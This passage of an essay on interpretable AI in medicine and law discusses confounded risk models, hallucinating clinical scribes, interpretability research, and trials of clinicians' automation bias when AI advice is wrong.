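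The project also tried a program that learned readable rules. One of its rules was that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. This was true in the records, because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that followed the rule would have sent asthmatic patients home without that treatment.

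The accuracy score could not reveal this, because the test patients came from the same records as the training patients. Asthmatic patients in the test set had usually received intensive care too, so a model scored better if it rated them low-risk.

The researchers saw the asthma rule in the readable program and inferred that the neural networks must have learned it too. They knew several ways to correct it, such as retraining without asthmatic patients, but they could not tell what else the networks had learned. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received more aggressive care, making their risk appear lower than it was. The project went ahead with logistic regression, which had learned the same asthma pattern but let the researchers correct it by changing one weight.

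Caruana and colleagues later returned to 14,199 of these patients with a model that adds up a separate curve for each fact about a patient, plus terms for ten pairs of facts. Its AUC was 0.857, slightly higher than 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for a random forest, which is much harder to read. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, which the earlier project had overlooked. The researchers suspected that these patients had also received earlier or more aggressive care, but the curves could not confirm this because they show only what the model learned from the records, not what caused the patterns in them.

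Whether the asthma pattern is an error depends on what the model is used for. Caruana (2022) points out that the unrepaired model is good for a health insurer, which wants to know what will happen to patients under usual care. But it needs repair before a doctor uses it to decide whom to treat.

### Hospital markers in X-rays

In *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained a neural network on images from the first two sources to detect pneumonia. It reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those sources, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana.

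Pneumonia was far more common in the Mount Sinai images (34.2%) than in those from the NIH (1.2%). A rule that ignored the image and ranked every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient reached an AUC of 0.861. A network could also identify which of the two sources an image came from more than 99.9% of the time. Testing the pneumonia network on each hospital separately would have raised suspicion without any look inside the model, because it scored only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH.

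To test whether networks exploited this difference, Zech and colleagues assembled groups of 20,000 patients with the same overall rate of pneumonia. When both hospitals had a rate of 5%, the AUC was 0.739 on images from those hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When they set the rates to 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on images from those hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. A developer who tested only on images from the original hospitals would have chosen the model that did worse in Indiana.

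Heat maps showed which parts of an image helped a network identify the hospital it came from, including a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture. But covering the tokens would not have solved the problem, because most regions of an image were enough on their own to identify the hospital. Within Mount Sinai, a network separated ward patients from emergency patients perfectly. The researchers worked out why only after looking through the images. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency images were stored with their colours inverted.

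Testing in Indiana revealed a problem, and the other experiments narrowed down the cause. Once developers know a cause, they can try to remove it. *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020) describes a model trained to ignore whether the X-rays passed through the patient from front to back or back to front. That direction is a clue to how ill someone is, because staff often X-ray bedridden patients from the front. The model did better than a standard model at outside hospitals.

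### A drug the patient never took

In both of these cases, the fault lay in what a model had learned. But a generative tool in a clinic or law office usually combines a database, a search program and a language model, so the cause of an error may lie outside the model. Gefen (2026), in *Her doctor's AI scribe put psychedelic mushrooms in her medical record*, reported on a patient who had agreed to AI transcription and then found a false claim of drug use in a medical letter. Neither she nor her doctor could have told from the letter alone how the claim got there.

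Suppose something similar happens to the woman with the kidney infection. When she goes home, the hospital's AI tool drafts a discharge summary for her family doctor. It lists warfarin, a blood thinner, among her regular medicines, but she has never taken it. There are four main possibilities, each of which has a counterpart in the filing about the client in a coma:

| Cause | In the discharge summary | In the court filing | What would identify it |
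|---|---|---|---|
| The record is wrong | A clinic once added warfarin to her medication list by mistake | The database contains a faulty copy of a decision | Comparing the record with an outside source, such as the pharmacy or the court |
| The search returned the wrong document | The tool found a letter about another patient with the same name | The tool found a decision from another state | A log of the documents that the model received |
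| The model misread the right document | A nurse's note mentions that her husband takes warfarin | The model took the losing side's argument for the court's ruling | Reading the passage, then rerunning the tool without it |
| The model invented the content | None of the documents mentions warfarin | None of the documents contains the precedent | Searching everything the model received |

Each cause needs a different repair. The hospital would have to correct the medication list, fix how the search program matches patients, or change how the tool handles notes about relatives. Training the model further would help with at most two of the four causes.

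An investigator would start with the log and search everything the model received for "warfarin" and its brand names. Suppose the only match is a line in a nurse's note from this admission: "Husband on warfarin, she sorts his tablets." The note is accurate and belongs to the right patient, which rules out the first two causes. A misreading now looks likely, but the log does not prove it. The woman also has an irregular heartbeat, for which doctors often prescribe warfarin, and the model might have added the drug for that reason. Asking the model would not show which explanation is right, because the reasons it gives may not be what produced the answer.

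The investigator can test whether the nurse's note led the tool to mention warfarin by rerunning it, as the council did with the home-help application. She runs the same version of the tool 20 times with the original documents and 20 times with the note removed. In this example, with made-up figures, warfarin appears in 14 of the 20 summaries written with the note and in 1 of the 20 written without it. If the note made no difference, chance would produce a gap this large only about once in 25,000 such experiments. One run of each kind would have been much less informative, since 6 of the 20 summaries written with the note did not mention warfarin.

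Removing a whole note also removes everything else in it, so the investigator should next change only the line about the husband. If she rewrites it as "Her husband takes warfarin; she does not" and the error almost disappears, the hospital has learned that the tool can misread abbreviated notes about relatives. It can then test the tool on similar notes, including those about relatives' allergies and illnesses.

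A replay can also mislead. If a second note repeated the line about the husband, removing only one note might change nothing because the other would still produce the error, so the investigator would have to remove both. The one summary that listed warfarin without the note suggests another cause, perhaps the irregular heartbeat. One error in 20 runs is compatible with a true rate anywhere from well under 1% to about 25%, so she would need many more runs to learn how often that second problem occurs.

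### Errors in deployed transcription tools

The warfarin investigation starts from written notes, but AI scribes now write many such notes. A scribe records the conversation between doctor and patient, transcribes it and drafts a note from the transcript, so errors can enter before there is any document to check.

OpenAI's Whisper, a widely used speech recognition model, produces a transcript one token at a time, much as a language model writes. Each token depends on the sound and on the text so far, so Whisper can keep producing fluent text when nobody is speaking. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) tested it on more than 13,000 clips from AphasiaBank, a collection that includes many speakers with a language disorder. About 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said, and 38% of these inventions were harmful, for example because they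 described violence or made false claims about people. Fortune (2024) reported a transcript that mentioned a nonexistent medicine, "hyperactivated antibiotics".

By then, more than 30,000 clinicians had started using Nabla's Whisper-based scribe, according to ABC News' *Researchers say an AI-powered transcription tool used in hospitals invents things* (2024). Nabla estimated that the tool had transcribed 7 million medical visits, and said it knew of the problem and was working on it. But the tool erased the recordings for "data safety reasons". If such a scribe writes "warfarin" in a note, the doctor cannot replay the visit to check whether anyone said the word.

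Later work has shown more precisely when Whisper invents text. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) notes that Koenecke's team found more invented text in recordings with long pauses, and cites a 2025 test in which Whisper's large-v3 version wrote text for 40.3% of clips that contained no speech. The fault may also spread, because developers train other speech models on Whisper's transcripts. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) names two such models, Distil-Whisper and Kotoba-Whisper. A company that builds a scribe on such a model may inherit an error that began with its supplier's supplier.

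Scribes also make mistakes when people are speaking. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations, none with a real patient, through three commercial scribes. They used language models to search the 565 resulting notes for errors, then had two models from different companies try to refute each possible error that seemed important. They found at least one confirmed error in 31.3% of the notes. A doctor on the team agreed with 20 of 21 sampled findings, and an independent clinician agreed with all 12 others they reviewed.

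Some of the errors closely resemble the warfarin example. One patient took ibuprofen for menstrual cramps, and the note listed nifedipine, a blood pressure drug that nobody had mentioned. Another note replaced Cetraben, a skin cream, with cetirizine, an antihistamine tablet. The names in each pair sound alike, so the speech recogniser may have misheard, but the language model that wrote the note could also have made the substitution. The finished note does not show which part failed, so a developer would have to compare it with the tool's intermediate transcript and the recording.

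The 31.3% depends heavily on how strictly the reviewers judged. When Fox and colleagues had the same model review a sample of the candidates, it upheld 9.3% of them under a strict instruction and 79.0% under a lenient one. The unit of measurement also matters. Pimenta, who works for the scribe company Tortus, and colleagues reported in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (2025) that 1.47% of sentences in AI-written notes contained hallucinations. If each sentence carried that risk independently, a note of 25 sentences would have about a 31% chance of containing at least one.

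Public bodies have found similar problems. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) reports that the province tested AI scribes on two simulated consultations before approving 20. Twelve of the 20 recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed, and nine invented information. Accuracy made up only 4% of the score, and a supplier could score zero on it and still win approval. The C.D. Howe Institute (2026), a Canadian think tank, considers these errors a manageable risk if buyers are disciplined and people review the notes. In England, the patient watchdog Healthwatch also found wrong drug names and diagnoses. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, reported that 27 scribes were in use and that none was regulated as a medical device.

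### What research on the internal mechanism adds

Replays can show that silence leads Whisper to invent text, but not which part of the model is responsible. In *Calm-Whisper* (2025), researchers switched off Whisper's attention heads, the units that carry out self-attention, one at a time. Three of the 20 heads they examined accounted for most of the inventions. Retraining only those three cut inventions on clips without speech by more than 80% and left accuracy on speech almost unchanged. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026), Aparin, Popov and colleagues instead adjusted selected internal features while the model was running. On their own set of clips without speech, this reduced the share of clips for which Whisper large-v3 invented text from 86.88% to 27.33%, though accuracy on speech fell slightly.

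Researchers have also traced a language model's reasoning about a diagnosis. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a short case about a pregnant woman with abdominal pain, high blood pressure and slightly abnormal liver tests. They asked which other symptom to check for, and the model's answer was visual disturbances. These are a sign of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, which the question had not mentioned.

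To trace this answer, they built a more readable substitute for parts of the model, whose features each tend to represent one concept. The woman's symptoms activated features for pre-eclampsia, which activated features for other signs of the condition. When the researchers suppressed the pre-eclampsia features in the original model, it proposed asking about reduced appetite instead, which fits a gallbladder problem. This is stronger evidence than a written explanation because they changed the supposed cause and the answer changed with it.

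The same study may explain why models invent some precedents. By default, Claude declined questions about people it did not know, but features that respond to familiar names switched this default off. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that Karpathy had not written. It apparently recognised his name without knowing his publications. A model that recognises a judge's name might invent a decision in the same way, although the researchers did not test court cases.

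Internal methods may be most useful when the suspected cause is not in any single document. A model can infer a patient's race from many details in a record, so deleting one line proves little. In 2025 Hiba Ahsan and colleagues located the numbers inside a language model that represented a patient's gender. Changing these numbers altered the patients in the case descriptions the model wrote, as well as its predictions of depression. The model's representation of race was more spread out and harder to change. In a later study, Ahsan and Byron Wallace found a feature in Google's Gemma 2 models that responded to both "African American" and "incarceration". Strengthening it made the model rate patients as more likely to become belligerent. Adjusting the feature to reduce bias worked in simple tests but less well in realistic clinical tasks.

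*Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) shows how internal evidence can narrow down the cause of an error. The study asked four models to rate 768 patients as at high or low risk of diabetes. The prompts specified how much worse it was to miss a patient than to raise a false alarm, or the reverse. If missing a patient is 20 times as bad, the model should flag anyone whose risk is above 1/21, or about 5%. If a false alarm is 20 times as bad, it should flag only those above 20/21, or about 95%.

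Liu and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the models' internal numbers. The classifiers could recover a patient's risk about as well as conventional prediction methods, as well as which kind of error the prompt called worse. Yet the models responded correctly to increases in an error's stated severity in only 2 of 12 combinations of model and wording. This suggests that they had the necessary information but failed to combine it, so a developer would gain little by repeating the severity in the prompt. The evidence is limited because the researchers did not test whether changing the internal numbers changed the models' responses. They also used one small dataset and models well behind the best of late 2026.

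These methods are still of limited use in ordinary practice. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from their tracing method on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Interpreting a trace could take hours even for a prompt of a few dozen words, and a hospital record may run to thousands. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) notes that much of the research uses small models and simplified tasks, and that prompting and further training often control a model's behaviour better than methods that act on its internals.

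Most internal methods also require access to the model's weights, the numbers set during training. Hospitals and law firms usually don't have this access, so they would have to ask the supplier, which may have to ask the model's developer.

### Whether logs and replays are enough

A hospital manager might reasonably object that none of this is necessary, because the investigator traced the warfarin error to one sentence with a log and some reruns, and all four causes in the table can be found the same way. Orgad and colleagues write that standard evaluations detect failures but "cannot explain their origins". That is true of an accuracy score, but a replay, which also tests the model from the outside, can identify which input caused an error.

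Some errors can be fixed without knowing their cause, so the second premise is too strong. Software can reject any drug in a discharge summary that is not on the patient's medication list, and a speech detector can remove silent stretches before Whisper processes them. But each filter stops only the type of error it was designed for. A tool that confuses the woman with her husband could still add his heart failure to her medical history.

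The objection is weaker when nobody suspects the cause. In the 1990s, the researchers could have changed "asthma" from yes to no in a neural network's input and seen the predicted risk rise, but they had no reason to try this until they read the rule that linked asthma to lower risk. They could read that rule because a simple program had produced it in readable form. Nobody can yet produce a comparable list of what a language model has learned, so the asthma case supports using readable models to predict risk more than it supports relying on today's methods of tracing language models.

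Logs and replays also depend on what the supplier keeps and discloses. Nabla's tool erased its recordings, and none of the three scribes that Fox and colleagues tested provided a version number. Without one, a hospital that reruns a consultation may not know whether it is still testing the same system. For most errors, a contract requiring the supplier to keep the inputs, retrieved documents and old model versions would help the hospital more than access to the model's weights.

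That contract would not explain why warfarin appeared in one of the 20 summaries written without the nurse's note. If the error kept recurring and no document explained it, the developer could examine the model's internal features for a link between irregular heartbeats and warfarin. The hospital would probably just check every drug against the medication list. That would keep warfarin out of the summary, but the model could still infer other things from her heartbeat.

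## Whether explanations lead users to trust the right answers

Investigators can use logs and replays to trace an error only after somebody has noticed it. The doctor or lawyer who reads the output is usually best placed to notice it sooner, and supporters of interpretable AI have long hoped that explanations would help. They argue that a system should show the grounds for its advice, because users should follow advice only when it is right and cannot judge that without seeing the grounds. Researchers can test this argument directly by checking whether people who see explanations accept more right advice and less wrong advice than people who don't.

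### More trust and better-placed trust

Trusting an AI system more improves decisions only when its advice is right. Yet developers often present explanations as a way to increase trust. Mannocci and colleagues, for example, want their diabetes prototype to help users "build trust in AI-assisted diagnostics".

Suppose a doctor makes 100 diagnoses with an AI system's help. Each is a choice between two conditions, so she gets the right answer whenever she rejects wrong advice and the wrong answer whenever she rejects right advice. She accepts 85% of right advice and 40% of wrong advice. If the AI is right in 80 cases, she accepts 68 of its 80 right answers and rejects 12 of its 20 wrong ones, which gives her 80 correct diagnoses. The table compares this with two kinds of explanation:

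| Explanation | Right advice she accepts | Wrong advice she accepts | Correct diagnoses if the AI is right in 80 cases | Correct diagnoses if the AI is right in 30 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 40% | 80 | 67.5 |
| Merely persuasive | 95% | 50% | 86 | 63.5 |
| Helps her tell right from wrong | 90% | 20% | 88 | 83 |

The persuasive explanation makes her more likely to accept the AI's answers, whether they are right or wrong. With the better AI, her score rises to 86, although she accepts 10 errors instead of 8. With the worse AI, perhaps the same product used on patients for whom it is less accurate, her score falls. An explanation that raises both acceptance rates equally will improve the average score whenever the AI is right more than half the time. A trial with a fairly accurate system can therefore make an explanation look useful even if it doesn't help users tell right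 answers from wrong ones.

With the better AI, the number of correct diagnoses differs by only two between the explanations, but the doctor accepts 10 errors with one explanation and 4 with the other. A trial therefore has to report separately how often people accept right advice and how often they accept wrong advice, though many report only the average.

### Doctors who received wrong advice

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan published the best-known early trial in 2023. They showed 457 hospital clinicians descriptions and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure and asked how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were each a cause. Some of the AI predictions they saw came from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased, for example to diagnose pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. About half the clinicians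 also saw heat maps marking the parts of the X-ray that had supposedly influenced the prediction.

Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. The ordinary model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 with heat maps. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, or by 9.1 with heat maps, a roughly two-point difference that is small enough to be due to chance. In the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Jabbour says the clinician has to understand what an explanation is communicating. A heat map shows which areas of an image influenced a model's output but not how they influenced it, so a doctor may well fill in her own reasoning.

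Experience only partly protects doctors from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The first ten suggestions were all right, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the rest.

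Training in the use of AI is not enough either. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, researchers in Pakistan recruited 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate a model's output critically. In summer 2025, each physician diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the advice contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases. That group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the group with error-free advice. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. About 70% of participants consulted the advice, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

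The researchers attribute the gap to automation bias, but the design can't isolate it. The comparison group had good advice on all six cases and the other physicians had it on only three, so some of the gap may come from the good advice they lacked. A third group with no AI would have shown how much worse physicians did with erroneous advice than with none.

Written cases may also exaggerate the problem. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a trial with real patients, in which researchers looked for signs that physicians had copied a chatbot's assessments into their notes. A classifier could barely distinguish notes by physicians who had the chatbot's help from notes by those who didn't. This suggests there was little wholesale copying, but it doesn't show what the physicians would have done with a wrong assessment.

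Doctors also reject good advice. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises three randomised trials in which physicians who used a language model did not clearly outperform the model working alone. They would have outperformed it if they had reliably kept its right answers and corrected its wrong ones. An explanation could therefore improve decisions by persuading doctors to accept more good advice, as long as it did not also lead them to accept more errors.

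### Written reasons

Language models can give reasons in words, which are easier to check than a heat map. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to four groups. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 cases from short descriptions and scans. The first group worked without a language model. The second saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, the third saw a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, and the fourth saw one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers did not correct GPT-4's mistakes.

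Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate, scoring 12.2 percentage points higher than the group without AI and 7.2 points higher than the group that saw little or no explanation. How often radiologists agreed with GPT-4 helps explain why. The ranges in the table reflect whether the explanation itself was correct.

| What the radiologist saw | How often GPT-4's first choice was right | Agreement when it was right | Agreement when it was wrong |
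|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, little or no explanation | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses | 65% | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 91–94% | 30% |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct GPT-4's errors. The figures support this only when the reasoning is compared with the list. Radiologists who saw the reasoning agreed with wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw almost no explanation, but they agreed with right ones more often. Asking for reasoning also made GPT-4 itself more accurate, so that group received better advice. The group's advantage remained after a statistical adjustment for this, but disappeared when the researchers compared only cases in which GPT-4 had been equally right or wrong in every format. That comparison also excluded the cases where the advice mattered most.

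The radiologists also did not seem to check the reasoning closely. When GPT-4's diagnosis was right but its step-by-step reasoning contained a mistake, they still agreed with the diagnosis 94% of the time.

The list of five options did the most harm. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that such a list looks complete, so doctors stop considering anything else. This is a problem for American device rules, which make it safer for a developer to offer several options than a single recommendation.

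### Citations that seem to support the answer

A citation gives the user something to check outside the model. In 2025 Sunnie Kim and colleagues had 308 people answer factual questions with help from a language model. Explanations made participants rely more on the model's answers, whether right or wrong. They relied less on wrong answers when the model also provided sources or when its explanation contradicted itself, since both gave them a way to notice that something was wrong.

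The most detailed evidence on doctors is less encouraging. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians each answer 16 multiple-choice questions about skin disease. The physicians first answered each question alone. They then saw the answer of a language model that had searched guidelines and a textbook, and the passages it cited. They judged whether each passage supported the model's answer, then kept or changed their own.

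Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. How they responded depended heavily on whether they thought at least one citation supported the model:

| Situation | At least one citation seemed to support the model | No citation seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, model right: she adopted its answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
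| Physician right, model wrong: she kept her own answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Giving weight to the citations was reasonable, because the model was right 93% of the time on questions where most physician raters found a supporting citation, compared with 66% on the others. But a wrong answer was hard to reject when a passage appeared to support it. The guideline on kidney infections could have the same effect in the case of the 70-year-old woman. A passage recommending ceftriaxone for such infections concerns the drug and disease in question, but does not establish that the drug is safe after a reaction to penicillin.

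The second row of the table is based on only 48 decisions. The physicians also rated the citations after seeing the model's answer, so those already partly persuaded may have rated them more generously. Chanda and colleagues did not vary the citations at random or include a group that saw none, so the results cannot show that the citations caused physicians to give up right answers. They recommend an experiment that pairs right and wrong answers with supporting, merely relevant and contradictory passages.

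### Warnings about particular answers

Another remedy is to show doctors which answers to doubt. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 physicians with AI training six written cases and optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. As in the 2025 trial, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic-light color. Each rating was an average from three language models of different families. Physicians who saw these signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than those who did not, with a margin of error from 1.4 to 13.9 points.

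The traffic-light signals did not explain why ChatGPT had given its advice. They worked more like a second opinion, helping physicians decide where to spend their effort. The trial did not isolate their effect from that of the general accuracy figure. It may also overstate how well the method works, because the researchers inserted the errors themselves. Other models may easily recognise an error that a person has planted in a good answer, but models trained on similar text can share a misconception, and the light would then be green despite the error.

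### Few studies of lawyers and judges

There is much less evidence about legal work. In *From Process to Evidence*, Williams (2026) examined the rules and guidance on AI for New York's courts and lawyers, and the research behind them. He looked for evidence of how often legal tools fail, how serious the failures are and how likely someone is to catch them. Existing studies measure how often particular products fail at one point in time. Williams found no study that measures how often lawyers catch the errors, although the rules depend on lawyers catching them.

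The largest experiment with judges had a different purpose. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) randomly assigned 1,559 Pakistani trial judges to three groups. The first group received JudgeGPT, an assistant that cites court decisions and statutes in footnotes, and training in how to use it. The second received JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law, and the third received only the course. They estimate that a district court with a typical share of judges from the first group resolved 1,848 more cases a year, an increase of 6.3%, while appeals fell slightly.

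Appeals are an indirect measure of mistakes, because many losing parties cannot afford to appeal and a party who trusts a wrong statement of the law has no reason to. The researchers did not insert errors into JudgeGPT's answers, so the experiment cannot show whether the judges would have opened the footnotes and rejected a bad answer.

Studies of law students have the same gap, because they measure productivity and learning. In *Building a Better Lawyer*, Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI summaries or highlighting helped 206 students work more efficiently on legal complaints. Minnesota Law's *AI and the Future of Human Legal Reasoning* describes a trial in which about 100 students analysed sources, applied them to a client's problem and revised a memo. Those who used AI early did better later, even without it, according to the American Arbitration Association's *Can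 AI Make Lawyers Better?*

There is more research on judges' use of risk scores, which *Man and machine* (2026) reviews. In one study, judges followed the recommendations of a pretrial risk tool 70% of the time. In a second study, which covered 62 judges, some outperformed an algorithm when they overruled it, apparently because they considered relevant facts such as violent charges. The less successful judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which predicted little. But judges can compare a score with their own estimate much more easily than they can compare ten pages of argument.

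### Why people accept advice they could have checked

As an AI system improves, each error takes longer to find. Suppose a check takes five minutes and catches any mistake. A doctor who checks every answer spends an average of 100 minutes per error found if one answer in 20 is wrong, and more than eight hours if one in 100 is wrong. She can reasonably check less as the system improves, but she will then miss more of the errors that remain. The registry entry for the 2025 trial in Pakistan, Veeva's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, lists pressure to be efficient and fatigue on long shifts among the likely causes of uncritical acceptance. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* adds that people defer to an algorithm more as its output becomes harder to verify.

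An explanation can help by making an AI's answer easier to check than to work out from scratch. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues showed this in 2023 with mazes for which an AI system suggested an exit. In hard mazes, people accepted fewer wrong answers when the system also highlighted its suggested path, because they could follow the line and see whether it crossed a wall. The highlighting made little difference in easy mazes, which people could solve almost as quickly as they could check the path.

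Most explanations in medicine and law are harder to check than a line through a maze. If the assistant links "mild childhood rash" to the exact sentence in the woman's notes, the doctor can check it in seconds. If it writes three accurate paragraphs about penicillin allergy in general, the doctor still has to search the file. The paragraphs take time to read and may make the advice more convincing without helping the doctor test it.

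No explanation makes it easier to find a precedent that the tool missed, since the lawyer still has to redo the research. Software can make citations easier to check, but it also raises false alarms. In one test that Williams describes, the most sensitive program found 83% of the incorrect citations but flagged more correct citations than incorrect ones.

Telling people to check AI output does not remove the effort of checking. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a 2026 case in a Mississippi federal court, a lawyer filed invented material even though the firm's written policy required lawyers to verify AI output independently. Training can instead steer people towards tasks where the output is easy to check. Judges who learned to use JudgeGPT itself asked it fewer open-ended legal questions and more often had it improve their own text. A judge can quickly see whether an edited paragraph still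 makes her point, because she wrote the original.

Fluent writing probably makes the problem worse. People often judge a colleague's competence partly by how clearly she explains herself, and a language model writes clearly whether or not it is right. LSJ's *The siren's song of GenAI* reports that researchers at the University of Wollongong use the term "verification drift" for lawyers' shift from initial caution to trust in polished answers. But *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that none of the studies it identified directly tested whether fluency increases automation bias. Such a test would have to present the same right and wrong advice in polished and clumsy versions.

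### What users say they want and what they do

Clinicians still say they want reasons, as they did in the Stanford survey of 1981. *Do I Trust the AI?* (2026), a study of physicians, concludes that they are unlikely to adopt a model's conclusions in high-risk situations without a transparent justification. In *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan*, 17 of 22 participants worried that AI would present wrong conclusions with great confidence. One surgeon feared that a junior doctor "may not feel able to question it".

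They are less demanding in experiments. Radiologists in Spitzer's trial who saw little or no explanation still agreed with GPT-4's correct diagnoses more than 80% of the time. Some would have reached the same diagnosis alone, but the lack of reasons did not make them dismiss the advice. Radiologists rated the three formats as similarly helpful, although those who saw the list accepted far more errors. A developer who chose a format based on users' preferences would therefore have missed the problem with the list.

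Doctors may also overestimate their own caution. In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, an interview study of German doctors training in general practice, one doctor said of an AI answer, "I would never simply adopt it". Three other interviewees acknowledged that a model's output had nearly swayed them in a particular case.

Surveys rarely make people choose between explanation and accuracy, and people's answers depend on how researchers frame the choice. In a 2021 Danish survey, Thomas Ploug and colleagues had 1,027 people compare imaginary hospital systems. Respondents gave the most weight to whether a doctor had final responsibility (47%), followed by whether the system explained its decisions (27%). The same year, Sabine van der Veer and colleagues reported on two citizens' juries in England, whose members heard from experts before deciding. The jurors preferred accuracy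 to explanation for medical uses such as diagnosing strokes, but valued explanation at least as highly as accuracy for hiring and criminal justice.

Lawyers have adopted generative AI without settling what they need from it. Williams cites surveys showing that the share of legal professionals using it rose from 14% to 26% in a year, and that more than 60% of 112 federal judges had used at least one AI tool in their work. In another survey, 83% of in-house legal leaders could not measure whether their spending on AI was working. The New York documents he analysed contain repeated requests for error rates on particular legal tasks and for independent testing of the tools.

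## Whether testing can replace explanation

If lawyers and doctors had reliable error rates for their tools, they might not need to know why a tool gave a particular answer. Several writers on medical AI have defended this view, arguing that hospitals should ask how often a system is right, and for which patients, instead of asking for explanations.

### Treatments that work before anyone knows why

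In 2019, Alex London used the aspirin and lithium examples discussed earlier to argue that nobody should prefer a readable system to a more accurate one as a general rule. This goes further than saying that doctors may use what they cannot explain, and London called a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice". He reasoned that medicine's theories about why treatments work are often incomplete or wrong, that careful trials can show that something works even when no theory explains it, and that a less accurate system harms patients through missed diagnoses and needless tests. For example, if 500 of 10,000 patients have a tumour, a readable system that finds 90% of the tumours misses 20 more than an opaque one that finds 94%.

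The history of medicine offers good evidence for the first premise, because trials have contradicted plausible explanations of why a treatment should work. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning, until a series of trials showed they were wrong. Researchers stopped a trial of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A early because the people taking them, who were already at high risk of lung cancer, developed more of it and died more often.

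London wanted each system, however high its score, restricted to the exact task for which it had been validated, compared with standard care in prospective trials, and audited continually. He blamed the asthma error on misuse because nobody had validated the model for deciding whom to send home. This is fair, but a trial of that use would have exposed the fault only by sending some asthmatic patients home.

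Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, replied that clinicians may prefer interpretable systems to more accurate opaque ones. A very accurate system helps nobody if doctors ignore it or misunderstand its output, so a preference for accuracy alone could also lead to deaths. Their reply depends on how doctors behave, and the trials in the previous section only partly support it, since radiologists accepted most of GPT-4's correct diagnoses with little or no explanation.

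### Explanations added after the fact

In 2021, Marzyeh Ghassemi, Lauren Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam objected to methods that explain an opaque model's answer after it is given, such as heat maps on X-rays. A heat map may highlight a region that contains both a cloudy patch of lung and the edge of the heart, and the doctor has to guess which one mattered. These methods also have no measured error rate for individual cases. The three researchers concluded that such explanations cannot establish that a decision about one patient is sound and may give false reassurance. They still considered them useful for auditing a model over many cases, but for safety they would rely on thorough validation, including at other hospitals.

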